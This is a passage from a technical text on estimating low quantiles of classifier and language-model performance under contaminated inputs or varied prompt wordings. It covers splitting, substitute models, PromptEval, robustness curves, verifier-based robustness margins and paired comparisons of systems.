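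In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) modified the method to need much less computation. At each step, they discard only the input furthest from failure and replace it with a modified copy of one of the remaining inputs. They also set the maximum number of steps so that the probability of wrongly accepting a network as robust is at most a given value. This guarantee requires enough random moves to make each replacement practically independent of the input it was copied from.

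For a critical failure probability p, the method's maximum number of predictions grows with log(1/p), whereas plain sampling needs a number proportional to 1/p. With p = 10⁻¹⁵, the method needed about 1,400 predictions per ImageNet photograph for one classifier at the lowest noise level. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ for 95% confidence, by the sample-size rule in the section on bounds.

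Tit and colleagues report needing four orders of magnitude fewer evaluations than the earlier method, but much of the reduction comes from using only two inputs at a time and 50 moves per replacement, instead of about 1,000 of each. Two inputs are enough to decide whether to accept or reject, but not to estimate the probability well. If the true value is 10⁻¹⁵, the number of steps to failure has a mean of 69 and a standard deviation of 8. Each step halves the estimate, so estimates from typical runs differ by a factor of several hundred.

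In their test on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the method also accepted nine cases that formal verification had not certified. They attribute these errors to the critical probability still being too high at 10⁻⁵⁰.

### From a failure probability to a quantile

A failure probability is the value of F at a fixed threshold, such as 0.86. To get the q-quantile, the tester can estimate this probability at several thresholds and look for the one where it equals q.

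Splitting makes this search unnecessary. The tester stops when the product of the surviving shares reaches q, rather than when the threshold reaches failure. The threshold at that point is the estimated quantile. If 10% survive each stage, the tester reaches the 0.1% quantile after three stages.

The version that replaces one sample at a time also lets the tester calculate how precise this estimate is. Let P be the true probability of a result at least as bad as the current threshold. After k steps with N samples, −ln P has a gamma distribution with mean k/N and variance k/N², according to a 2011 theorem that Tit and colleagues use. The tester therefore takes about N ln(1/q) steps to estimate the quantile at level q, and more to get a tolerance bound. With N = 10 and q = 10⁻¹⁰, the estimate takes 230 steps, and a bound with 99% confidence takes 267 by Tit and colleagues' calculations.

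Splitting is worthwhile only for very rare results. Suppose a tester applies it to whole rounds, with N = 100 and 20 moves per replacement, and each move requires a new round. The table shows how many plain rounds would give the same precision if the replacements were perfectly independent.

| Quantile level | Rounds with splitting | Plain rounds with the same standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6,100 | 630 |
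| 1% | 9,300 | 2,150 |
| 0.1% | 13,900 | 14,500 |
| 0.0001% | 27,700 | 7.2 million |

Splitting needs almost ten times as many evaluations as plain sampling to estimate the 5% quantile, and about the same number to estimate the 0.1% quantile. The theorem also assumes a continuous distribution, but accuracy moves in steps, so a tester would need a finer measure to rank the rounds, such as the average margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong one.

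### Cheap substitute models

A substitute model predicts the score of a round from a description of its contamination, such as the severity and the number of wrong values. The tester fits the model to some real rounds and can then generate a million predicted scores with very little computation. The quantile of these predictions has hardly any sampling error, but it can differ from the quantile of the real scores.

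Predictions usually vary less than the scores. Suppose a substitute fitted by least squares has a correlation of 0.9 with the true accuracy in the running example. The standard deviation of its predictions is 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018, so their 5% quantile is 0.870 instead of 0.867. The worst case looks better than it is, and making more predictions doesn't correct this. The bias is 0.0033, as large as the standard error from about 160 real rounds. It can be much larger if the worst rounds involve a kind of failure that didn't occur in the rounds used for fitting.

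The tester can avoid most of this bias by using the substitute only to correct the results of real rounds. Dong and Nakayama describe the general method, called control variates. A million predictions give the substitute's own 5% quantile almost exactly. If the substitute predicts scores below that value for 8% of the contaminations in the real rounds, the tester has drawn unusually bad contamination and can adjust the estimate of F to correct for it. The adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between whether the real score lies below its 5% quantile and whether the prediction lies below its own.

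This correlation, ρ, is lower than the correlation between the predicted and real scores. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, ρ is only about 0.62, and the variance falls by 38%. Reducing the variance by a factor of four requires the scores to have a correlation of almost 0.99. A moderately good substitute is therefore more useful for choosing an importance-sampling shift. If the substitute is wrong, the weights still correct for the altered sampling, although the variance may be high.

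### PromptEval: filling gaps between wordings and items

The methods so far reduce the number of rounds. PromptEval (Maia Polo et al., 2024) reduces the number of items per round, where each round is one wording from its list of prompt templates. It tries each wording on only a few questions and uses a statistical model to predict the other results.

With a budget of 200 answers for 100 wordings, for example, each wording gets two questions, so its observed accuracy can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. If every wording has a true accuracy of about 0.70, the model will get both questions wrong on roughly nine of them, and the estimated 5% quantile will be 0. With 1,600 answers, or 16 questions per wording, the estimate is still only about 0.50. The spread of observed accuracies widens in the same way when a tester draws new items for every round.

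PromptEval separates the effect of the wording from the difficulty of the question. It assumes that wording i leads to a correct answer on question j with probability

P(Yᵢⱼ = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))),

where θᵢ measures how good the wording is and βⱼ how hard the question is. Psychologists use this formula, the Rasch model, to compare people who have taken different test questions. Raising θ by 0.2 increases the probability of a correct answer from 70% to 74%, for example.

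The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose which wording to try on which question so that all wordings, and all questions, appear about equally often.
2. Collect the answers and fit the θ and β values by logistic regression, which takes a few seconds.
3. For each wording, combine the observed results with the predicted probabilities for the questions it has not been tried on.
4. Sort the resulting 100 scores and read off the quantiles.

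Two answers per wording are too few to estimate 100 separate θ values well. The better versions of PromptEval therefore calculate θ from features of the wording, such as the number of line breaks and colons, or 25 numbers that a language model derives from it. Answers to one wording then also help estimate θ for similar wordings.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested this on three benchmarks where they had results for every wording on every question. They measured the absolute difference between the estimated and the true quantile for budgets of 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 answers per task. All versions did much better than averaging the observed results. With text features, 200 answers were enough to estimate the median accurately, which in most cases saved more than 99% of the computing. The 5% and 95% quantiles usually needed more answers.

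For MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, they report accurate quantiles across 100 wordings from about 28,000 answers, as many as running the test twice would produce. Running it with every wording would take 1.4 million. The advantage over simple averaging was smaller when they kept only a fifth of the wordings.

The outer quantiles are harder to estimate partly because the method resembles a substitute model. With 200 answers and about 250 questions per MMLU subject, more than 99% of each wording's score comes from predictions. Two wordings with the same features receive the same θ, so the estimates almost erase any real difference between them, and the estimated distribution can be too narrow. The model also has no term for a wording that helps on some questions and hurts on others. Maia Polo and colleagues prove that the estimated quantiles converge to the true ones as the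 numbers of wordings and questions grow, but the proof assumes that the model is correct and doesn't provide a standard error for a particular budget.

The researchers ran 15 openly available language models on MMLU with all 100 wordings. For most models, the scores for the best and worst wordings differed by about 10 percentage points on average within a subject. If the scores are roughly normal, a range of 10 points among 100 wordings implies a standard deviation of 2 points, the same as in the running example, and a distance of 6.6 points between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

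Over all 57 subjects together, the differences were relatively small, and the same model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, came first with every wording. The good wordings also differed from model to model, so a tester can't assume that the worst wordings for one model are the worst for another.

### Work since PromptEval

The models in that study are now old, but researchers still have limited evaluation budgets. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the best-ranked prompt often changes between evaluations, especially when the budget is small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates the effect of a small sample with a student who compares every pair of eight prompts. The proposed analysis could rule out the worst prompt in only 3% of simulated tests with 20 test items, but in 97% with 80 items.

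Other recent methods select which task the model answers next. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) divide a fixed budget between new tasks and repeated runs of the same tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, their confidence intervals were narrower than those from random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. Random sampling would need about twice the budget to achieve that reduction. However, their intervals are for average performance, and the best division for estimating an average may not be the best for a tail quantile.

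*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) estimates something closer to a quantile, the number of prompts in a benchmark that exceed a threshold. Its method repeatedly chooses the prompt on which another answer seems most useful. Until the method has tried a prompt, that prompt's contribution comes entirely from a prior, the assumption made before seeing any data. On three of four benchmarks, the method had tried every prompt by the time it had collected twice as many answers as there were prompts. On JailbreakBench, which tests whether models resist attempts to bypass their safety rules, this took four times as many answers as prompts. The choice of prior still had a large effect there, because the estimates were far below the true count of 95.

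*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) ranks the 15 models in PromptEval's MMLU data by their average performance over the 100 wordings. Averaging is reasonable for that purpose, but a model that does badly with unfavourable wordings can look the same as a more consistent one. *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals* (2026) fits a statistical model in two stages and computes confidence intervals for single prompts. The intervals leave out the error from the first stage, so they may be too narrow. A tester who computes a standard error for a PromptEval quantile would likewise need to include the error from every stage of the fit, for instance by repeating the whole fit on resampled wordings and questions.

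### Is a new wording contamination?

Rewording resembles contamination because it changes the input but leaves the correct answer and the system unchanged. Each wording also applies to every question in a round, so it acts like a severity shared by those questions.

But a different wording is not an error. "Answer:" and "Answer -" are equally legitimate, and neither hides information from the model, whereas a sensor stuck at zero does. Wordings also have no natural probability. A tester can measure how often a sensor fails, but the 5% quantile over wordings depends on which wordings someone chose to list. Maia Polo and colleagues generated their MMLU wordings by systematically exchanging separators, spaces and similar elements. A list with more unusual formats might have given a lower quantile for the same model. They describe the choice of wordings as the main remaining difficulty. Typing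 mistakes in a prompt, however, do contaminate the input, and a tester could estimate their frequency from real messages.

PromptEval's statistical model can still be useful for contaminated inputs if the tester replaces wordings with rounds and uses the known severity as a feature. θ then describes how mild the contamination is in a round. This should work for a dirty lens that affects all images, provided the same images are usually the most vulnerable.

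This method fails when contamination affects each item independently. In the earlier example with 1,000 items and a 10% chance of contamination for each, no round is designed to be more severe than another, and the scores differ only because chance selects different items. A correctly fitted model would give every round almost the same θ and a predicted accuracy of about 0.9025. The estimated 5% quantile would then be close to 0.9025, although the true value is 0.891.

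## Repeating the estimate across contamination levels and systems

A worst-case quantile describes performance at one contamination level. Testers often don't know how much contamination a system will face, and the amount can rise over time, for example as a sensor wears out. They can repeat the estimate at increasing levels and plot the quantiles as a curve, as Muma and Zoubir did in their quantile bias curves for statistical estimators. The curve shows how much contamination the system can tolerate before its worst-case performance becomes unacceptable.

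The running example needs one more assumption to produce a curve. Suppose the accuracy of a round at contamination level ℓ is

0.95 − ℓ(0.05 + 0.02 Z),

where the severity Z of the round has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Clean inputs (ℓ = 0) give an accuracy of 0.95, and ℓ = 1 gives the familiar distribution with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.02. The true 5% quantile is about 0.95 − 0.083ℓ, so it falls to 0.867 at ℓ = 1 and 0.784 at ℓ = 2.

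### Separate draws and shared draws

If the tester draws new contamination at every level, the errors of the estimates are independent and the curve is jagged. With 100 rounds per level, the standard error at ℓ = 1 is 0.0042, while the true quantile falls by only 0.0041 between ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 1.05. About one time in four, the estimate rises between these two levels, so more contamination appears to improve performance.

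Jaggedness also distorts estimated thresholds. The true 5% quantile drops below 0.86 at ℓ = 1.09, but a tester who raises ℓ in steps of 0.01 and stops at the first estimate below 0.86 will stop at about 1.03 on average. Each level tested is another chance of an unlucky low estimate, so a finer grid makes the tester stop even earlier.

The tester can instead reuse the same random numbers at every level. For additive noise, the tester keeps each round's random errors and changes only their multiplier. For replacement, the tester assigns each value a random number between 0 and 1 and corrupts the values whose number is below ε. Raising ε then adds errors without changing the existing ones. In the example, every round keeps its severity, so the same round has the fifth-lowest score at every level and the estimated curve is a straight line. The curve crosses a score of 0.86 at a level of 1.08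 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.055.

The straight line is no more accurate than the jagged curve at any single level. If it is 0.004 too low at ℓ = 1, it is 0.008 too low at ℓ = 2, and readers can't see the error in the plot. With separate draws, they can at least see roughly how large the sampling error is from how jagged the curve is.

Separate draws are also better for fitting a curve. Suppose the tester knows that the true curve is a straight line starting at 0.95, and fits such a line to estimates at 20 levels. With separate draws, the errors average out, and the standard error at ℓ = 1 falls from 0.0042 to about 0.001. With shared draws, all 20 estimates contain the same error, so the standard error stays at 0.0042. But shared draws are better for measuring a change between levels. With them, the estimated drop from ℓ = 1 to ℓ = 1.05 has a standard error of 0.0002 instead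 of 0.006.

### One confidence statement for many levels

A confidence level of 95% applies to one bound at a time. If a tester computes bounds at 20 levels from separate draws, each with a 5% risk of error, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. To get all 20 right with 95% confidence, the tester can use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of levels and leaves 0.25% for each. If the lowest score is the bound on the 5% quantile, the correction raises the number of rounds per level from 59 to 117 for 20 levels, and to 149 for 100 levels.

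The correction is also valid for shared draws, but it can require more rounds than necessary. In the example, the lowest score comes from the same round at every level, so the 20 bounds are either all correct or all wrong, and 59 rounds are enough. A tester can't count on the same round scoring lowest at every level, because a round with a few large errors may be among the best at one level and among the worst at another.

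If the quantile can only fall as contamination increases, a bound at ℓ = 1 also holds at every lower level. A tester who needs a guarantee up to that level can then run all the rounds at ℓ = 1. The assumption is plausible for random noise but less so for changes in brightness, because a dark image may become easier to classify when brightened.

### The robustness curves of Levene and Harris

Levene and Harris draw such curves for five neural networks. They define the robustness of a network as

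ρ(σ, α) = min{θ : P(L(σ) ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − α},

where L(σ) is the loss on the test set under noise of size σ. They set α to 0.05, so ρ is the 95% quantile of the loss, and they call a network θ-robust if this quantile equals θ. A smaller θ means a more robust network.

L is the mean squared error for networks that predict a number and a version of the Brier score for classifiers. This score is half the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class and 0 for the others), averaged over the items. It ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1 (as wrong as possible).

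The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of σ times that of the feature. Each numeric value receives noise with probability p, which is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and categorical features stay clean. Levene and Harris raise σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and plot the quantile divided by the clean loss. They then fit a Gompertz function, an S-shaped curve common in studies of growth:

f(σ) = d + (a − d) exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

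Here d and a are the lower and upper limits, b controls the steepness, and c is the noise level at which the curve rises fastest.

The table shows the results with noise on every numeric value. The quantiles at σ = 1 come from the fitted curves.

| Data set | Inputs | Clean loss | σ at which the quantile is twice the clean loss | Quantile at σ = 1, as a multiple of the clean loss | Robustness index |
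|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths in the US | Calendar year | 10.19 | 0.055 | 94 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination rates | Index number | 12.82 | 0.073 | 52 | 0.66 |
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 784 pixels | 0.0137 | 0.153 | 29 | 0.17 |
| Breast tumours | 30 measurements | 0.0203 | 0.303 | 5.2 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | 28 features, 19 of them categorical | 0.1059 | not reached | 1.9 | 0.28 |

The first two data sets have only 31 items each, and Levene and Harris test these networks on their training data, as a proof of concept. Noise on a calendar year hardly resembles a real fault. The standard deviation of 31 consecutive years is 8.9 years, so the loss doubles when the year is typically off by about six months. At σ = 1, about a quarter of the noisy inputs fall outside the 31 years, where the network had no training data.

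The number of items also matters, because independent noise averages out less over 31 items than over the 1,000 test images from MNIST. For a model that responds linearly to noise, this difference alone would lower the doubling point by more than 20%.

The order of the three classifiers largely reflects their performance on clean data. Giving both classes equal probability results in a loss of 0.25, only 2.4 times the heart disease network's clean loss, so its quantile has little room to double. Giving all ten digits equal probability results in a loss of 0.45, which is 33 times the MNIST network's clean loss. The fitted upper limits for heart disease and MNIST, 2.2 and 31, are close to these ratios. A poor classifier has little performance to lose, so it can look robust on this scale. The heart disease network also has an easier test, since 19 of its 28 features never receive noise.

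When p, the share of corrupted values, falls from 1 to 0.25, the doubling point for the breast tumour network rises from σ = 0.303 to σ = 0.605. The product pσ², the average noise variance per value, is between 0.092 and 0.094 at the doubling point for all four values of p, so only the total amount of noise seems to matter for this network. For MNIST, the same change in p raises the doubling point from 0.153 to 0.465 and pσ² from 0.023 to 0.054, so small errors in every pixel do more damage than the same variance concentrated in a quarter of them.

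### How exact are the thresholds?

The doubling points are among the thresholds that Levene and Harris report without standard errors. They also don't give the number of rounds in their description of the experiments, so readers can't calculate how much the thresholds would change if the experiments were repeated.

The fit also adds error. Without noise, the quantile equals the clean loss, so every curve should start at 1, but the fitted curve starts at 1.25 for cancer deaths and at 0.63 for MNIST. The reported R², the share of variation the fit explains, is above 0.99 for every curve, but this mainly reflects the large values at high noise levels, where the cancer curve reaches 94. If the cancer curve is also 0.25 too high at the doubling point, its true threshold is about 0.07 instead of 0.055, almost the same as the threshold for flu vaccination. Correcting the MNIST curve in the same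 way would lower its threshold from 0.153 to about 0.13.

Levene and Harris also mark the knee of each curve, the point of strongest curvature before the steepest part, and recommend it as the threshold for classifiers. For MNIST, the knee is at σ = 0.187, where the quantile is already 2.8 times the clean loss. For the breast tumour network with noise on every value, the knee is at zero, so this threshold would allow no noise. A limit on the loss itself, which the user can derive from the consequences of errors, seems more useful than a knee or a doubling.

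### Why the index reverses the order

To rank the five networks, Levene and Harris first remove the vertical scale from each curve:

(f(σ) − d)/(a − d) = exp(−exp(−b(σ − c))).

The rescaled curves all run between 0 and 1. For each pair of networks, Levene and Harris calculate the share of the range from σ = 0 to σ = 1 over which one rescaled curve lies below the other. A network's robustness index is the average of its shares against the other four networks.

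The cancer deaths network ranks first with an index of 0.99, although its loss doubles soonest and rises the most, while the heart disease network ranks fourth even though its loss never doubles. At σ = 0.5, the cancer curve has completed 11% of its rise and the heart disease curve 37%, so the cancer network is more robust there according to the index. But the quantile is 26 times the clean loss for the cancer network and 1.5 times for the heart disease network.

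The index also depends on extrapolation. The fitted upper limit for cancer deaths is 242, but the curve reaches only 94 at the highest noise level that Levene and Harris tested. The cancer network looks robust because its loss is still far below the fitted limit. The index measures how late in the noise range a curve becomes steep, which is a poor measure of how much damage the noise does, so it should not guide a choice between systems.

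### Choosing the levels adaptively

Levene and Harris estimate up to 101 quantiles for each curve. A tester who only wants to know where performance crosses a threshold can manage with far fewer levels. Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues, in *Efficient Computation of Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, measure robustness to an alteration such as blur as the share of its range over which accuracy stays at or above a threshold. Their algorithm, ASAP, starts with the accuracy at both ends of the range and works as follows:

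1. Draw two parabolas with a chosen curvature through two neighbouring points, one bending upwards and one downwards, and assume that the true accuracy curve lies between them.
2. If the two points are on the same side of the threshold and neither parabola crosses it, measure nothing more in this interval.
3. Otherwise, measure the accuracy at the midpoint and treat both halves in the same way, until the intervals are shorter than a chosen minimum.

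Arcaini and colleagues tested ASAP on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for breast tissue, with seven alterations each and a threshold of 80% accuracy. For comparison, they also measured accuracy at 1,024 evenly spaced levels of each alteration. ASAP used between 16 and 225 levels and took 78% to 98% less time, and its result was never off by more than two percentage points.

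In many of these cases, the number of levels matters more than their placement. In seven of the 14, the accuracy never fell below the threshold, and evenly spaced levels also gave the right answer. In five of the other seven, ASAP came closer to the right answer than the same number of evenly spaced levels. The largest gain was for blurred digits, where 16 evenly spaced levels overestimated robustness by 6 percentage points and ASAP was off by 0.1.

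ASAP also calculates a maximum error, which holds only if the chosen curvature is large enough. The actual error exceeded this maximum once, for zoomed digits, where it was 1.72 percentage points and the stated maximum was 0.29. Doubling the curvature reduced the error to 0.03. A tester without the 1,024 measurements for comparison would not have noticed that the error was above the maximum.

The parabolas do not account for the sampling error of the estimated quantiles. With the curvature that Arcaini and colleagues used, the band around two points 0.01 apart extends 0.0032 beyond the line between them, which is less than the standard error of the 5% quantile from 100 rounds in the example. With separate draws, the search could therefore skip intervals that contain a crossing, or keep dividing intervals because of noise.

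Shared draws make the estimated curve smooth enough for such a search, but the curve still has sampling error. In the example, the estimated crossing point has a standard deviation of 0.055. Five halvings of the range from ℓ = 0 to ℓ = 2 narrow the crossing to an interval of 0.0625 and require estimates at seven levels in total. Further halvings would not reduce the sampling error, so the rest of the budget is better used on additional rounds.

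### The robustness margin

The curves give the performance at a chosen contamination level. Testers can also ask how much contamination it takes to change the answer for each input. The critical perturbation of an image is the largest change per pixel at which the classification is certain to stay correct. Some larger changes cause a misclassification.

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Bosman, Berger and colleagues studied how the critical perturbation size is distributed over images. They found this size for each image with a verifier, a program that either proves that no perturbation of a given size changes the network's answer or finds one that does. They tested several sizes in parallel, rather than one at a time as in a binary search, and cancelled runs that an earlier result had made unnecessary. For example, a proof for changes of up to 0.05 per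 pixel also covers 0.03.

The robustness margin is a low quantile of this distribution. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, define it as the perturbation size ε_q for which

P(ε* < ε_q) = q,

where ε* is the critical perturbation of a random image that the network classifies correctly when clean. With q = 0.05, a margin of 0.02 means that 95% of these images withstand every change of up to 2% of the brightness range in each pixel.

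This is a quantile over inputs, not over rounds. It involves no random contamination, because the verifier searches for the most damaging perturbation of each image. The sample size is the number of images, and each image takes a lot of computing. Kielhöfer's earlier master's thesis, *Robustness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), reports 4,049 to 10,792 hours of computing per network for about 1,000 images.

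Kielhöfer and colleagues estimate the margin with two confidence intervals. One is the order-statistic interval described earlier, with images in place of rounds. They calculate the other from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the critical perturbations, assuming that these logarithms follow a normal distribution.

They compared the two methods on three networks that classify MNIST digits. They drew samples of 10 to 850 values, with replacement, from critical perturbations they had already computed, and repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size. They treated one network as more robust than another if its interval lay entirely above the other's. The order-statistic method needed at least 200 images to identify the more robust network reliably, and the log-normal method needed about 100. Both methods were much more likely to show no difference than to rank the wrong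 network as more robust.

The order-statistic method was unreliable with fewer than 20 images, often finding a difference between two networks with about the same margin. Kielhöfer and colleagues attribute this to high variance, but the formula also contributes because it always returns an interval, even if the sample is too small for 95% confidence. With 20 images, the interval runs from the lowest to the fourth-lowest value. By the binomial sum, its true confidence is 63% if there are no ties. With 10 images, it is 39%.

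The log-normal assumption is not safe for every network. In a statistical test by Bosman and colleagues, 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks were consistent with it, but most networks trained to resist attacks were not. Order statistics are the better choice for networks trained this way, which a tester is likely to have when robustness matters.

The evidence is mixed even for ordinary networks. In the thesis, Kielhöfer tested a different log-normal method, which stopped after about 30 images, on the same three networks. Its intervals overlapped with the order-statistic interval from about 1,000 images in 95, 81 and 86 of 100 runs, and Kielhöfer concluded that the assumption was too strict. The later paper reports that the log-normal intervals are accurate. However, its criterion is that the range covered by most of the 1,000 intervals overlaps with the reference interval, which can happen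 even if many single intervals miss it.

The thesis and the paper also rank the networks differently. In the thesis, the 95% interval for the 5% quantile is 0.017 to 0.025 for mnist-net_256x4, compared with 0.009 to 0.017 and 0.007 to 0.015 for the other two, so mnist-net_256x4 is the most robust. In the paper, it is the least robust and the other two are about equal. The paper does not explain the reversal. Its results on sample sizes may still hold, but readers should not rely on either ranking.

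Kielhöfer and colleagues recommend adding images and recomputing the intervals until they no longer overlap. This saves computing time, but the tester should fix the number of recomputations in advance and divide the permitted risk among them, as with repeated looks at a tolerance bound.

### Comparing two systems on the same draws

Checking whether separate intervals overlap is an inefficient way to compare two systems. Two 95% intervals of the same width stop overlapping only when the estimates differ by 2.8 times the standard error of their difference, whereas 1.96 times would be enough for a test at the 95% level. Separate intervals also ignore any correlation between the two sets of scores. Bosman and colleagues found that an image that is easy to perturb for one network tends to be easy for others too, so testing networks on the same images would cancel part of the error in the estimated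 difference.

Suppose classifier A is the running example, and classifier B has a mean accuracy of 0.905 with the same standard deviation of 0.02. Their true 5% quantiles are 0.867 and 0.872, a difference of 0.005. With 100 separate rounds for each classifier, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.0042 × √2 ≈ 0.0060, which is larger than the true difference.

If the tester runs both classifiers on the same contaminated inputs, a severe round lowers both scores, so the errors partly cancel in the difference between the two estimates. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of that difference falls to 0.0037. With separate rounds for each classifier, the tester would need 2.6 times as many to reach the same standard error.

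Means benefit much more than tail quantiles. The same correlation reduces the variance of the difference in mean accuracy to a tenth. For the estimated 5% quantiles, the correlation falls to 0.62, as it did for control variates, because only 64% of the rounds in A's worst 5% are also in B's worst 5%.

Sharing the draws requires no extra evaluations. If both classifiers are tested on the same items, part of the item error cancels too. The tester can estimate the standard error of the difference by bootstrapping the rounds, keeping the two scores from each round together.

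Shared draws also reduce the bias from picking the classifier with the highest estimate. If a tester estimates the 5% quantile for each of ten equally good classifiers, using 100 separate rounds per classifier, the highest estimate is about 0.005 too high on average. With shared draws and a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.003 too high. The tester can remove this bias by running the winner again on new draws.

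### The difference of quantiles is not the quantile of the differences

For averages, it makes no difference whether the tester subtracts the scores of each round first or averages them first. For quantiles, the two calculations answer different questions. Suppose a camera has five equally likely faults, and two classifiers have the following accuracies:

| Fault | Classifier A | Classifier B | B − A |
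|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.86 | 0.94 | +0.08 |
| Darkness | 0.88 | 0.92 | +0.04 |
| Grain | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Glare | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 |
| Tilt | 0.94 | 0.86 | −0.08 |

The 20% quantile is 0.86 for both classifiers, so the difference of the quantiles is zero. The 20% quantile of the differences is −0.08, because B is eight percentage points worse than A when the camera tilts. Both results are correct because the classifiers have equally bad worst cases under different faults.

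The two calculations can differ in sign. In the earlier comparison, B's 5% quantile is 0.005 higher than A's. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference B − A in a round has a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.0089, so its 5% quantile is 0.005 − 1.645 × 0.0089 ≈ −0.010. B has the better worst case, but it scores below A in 29% of rounds, and by about one percentage point or more in 5% of rounds.

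The tester can estimate the quantile of the differences only by scoring both classifiers on the same draws. If the tester subtracted scores from unrelated rounds, the difference would have a standard deviation of 0.028 and a 5% quantile of −0.042, but these values would describe two classifiers running under different conditions.

A buyer choosing between A and B should compare their quantiles, since the buyer will use only one of them. An operator replacing A with B may care more about the quantile of the differences, because users who have adapted to A's weaknesses will notice the inputs on which B is worse.
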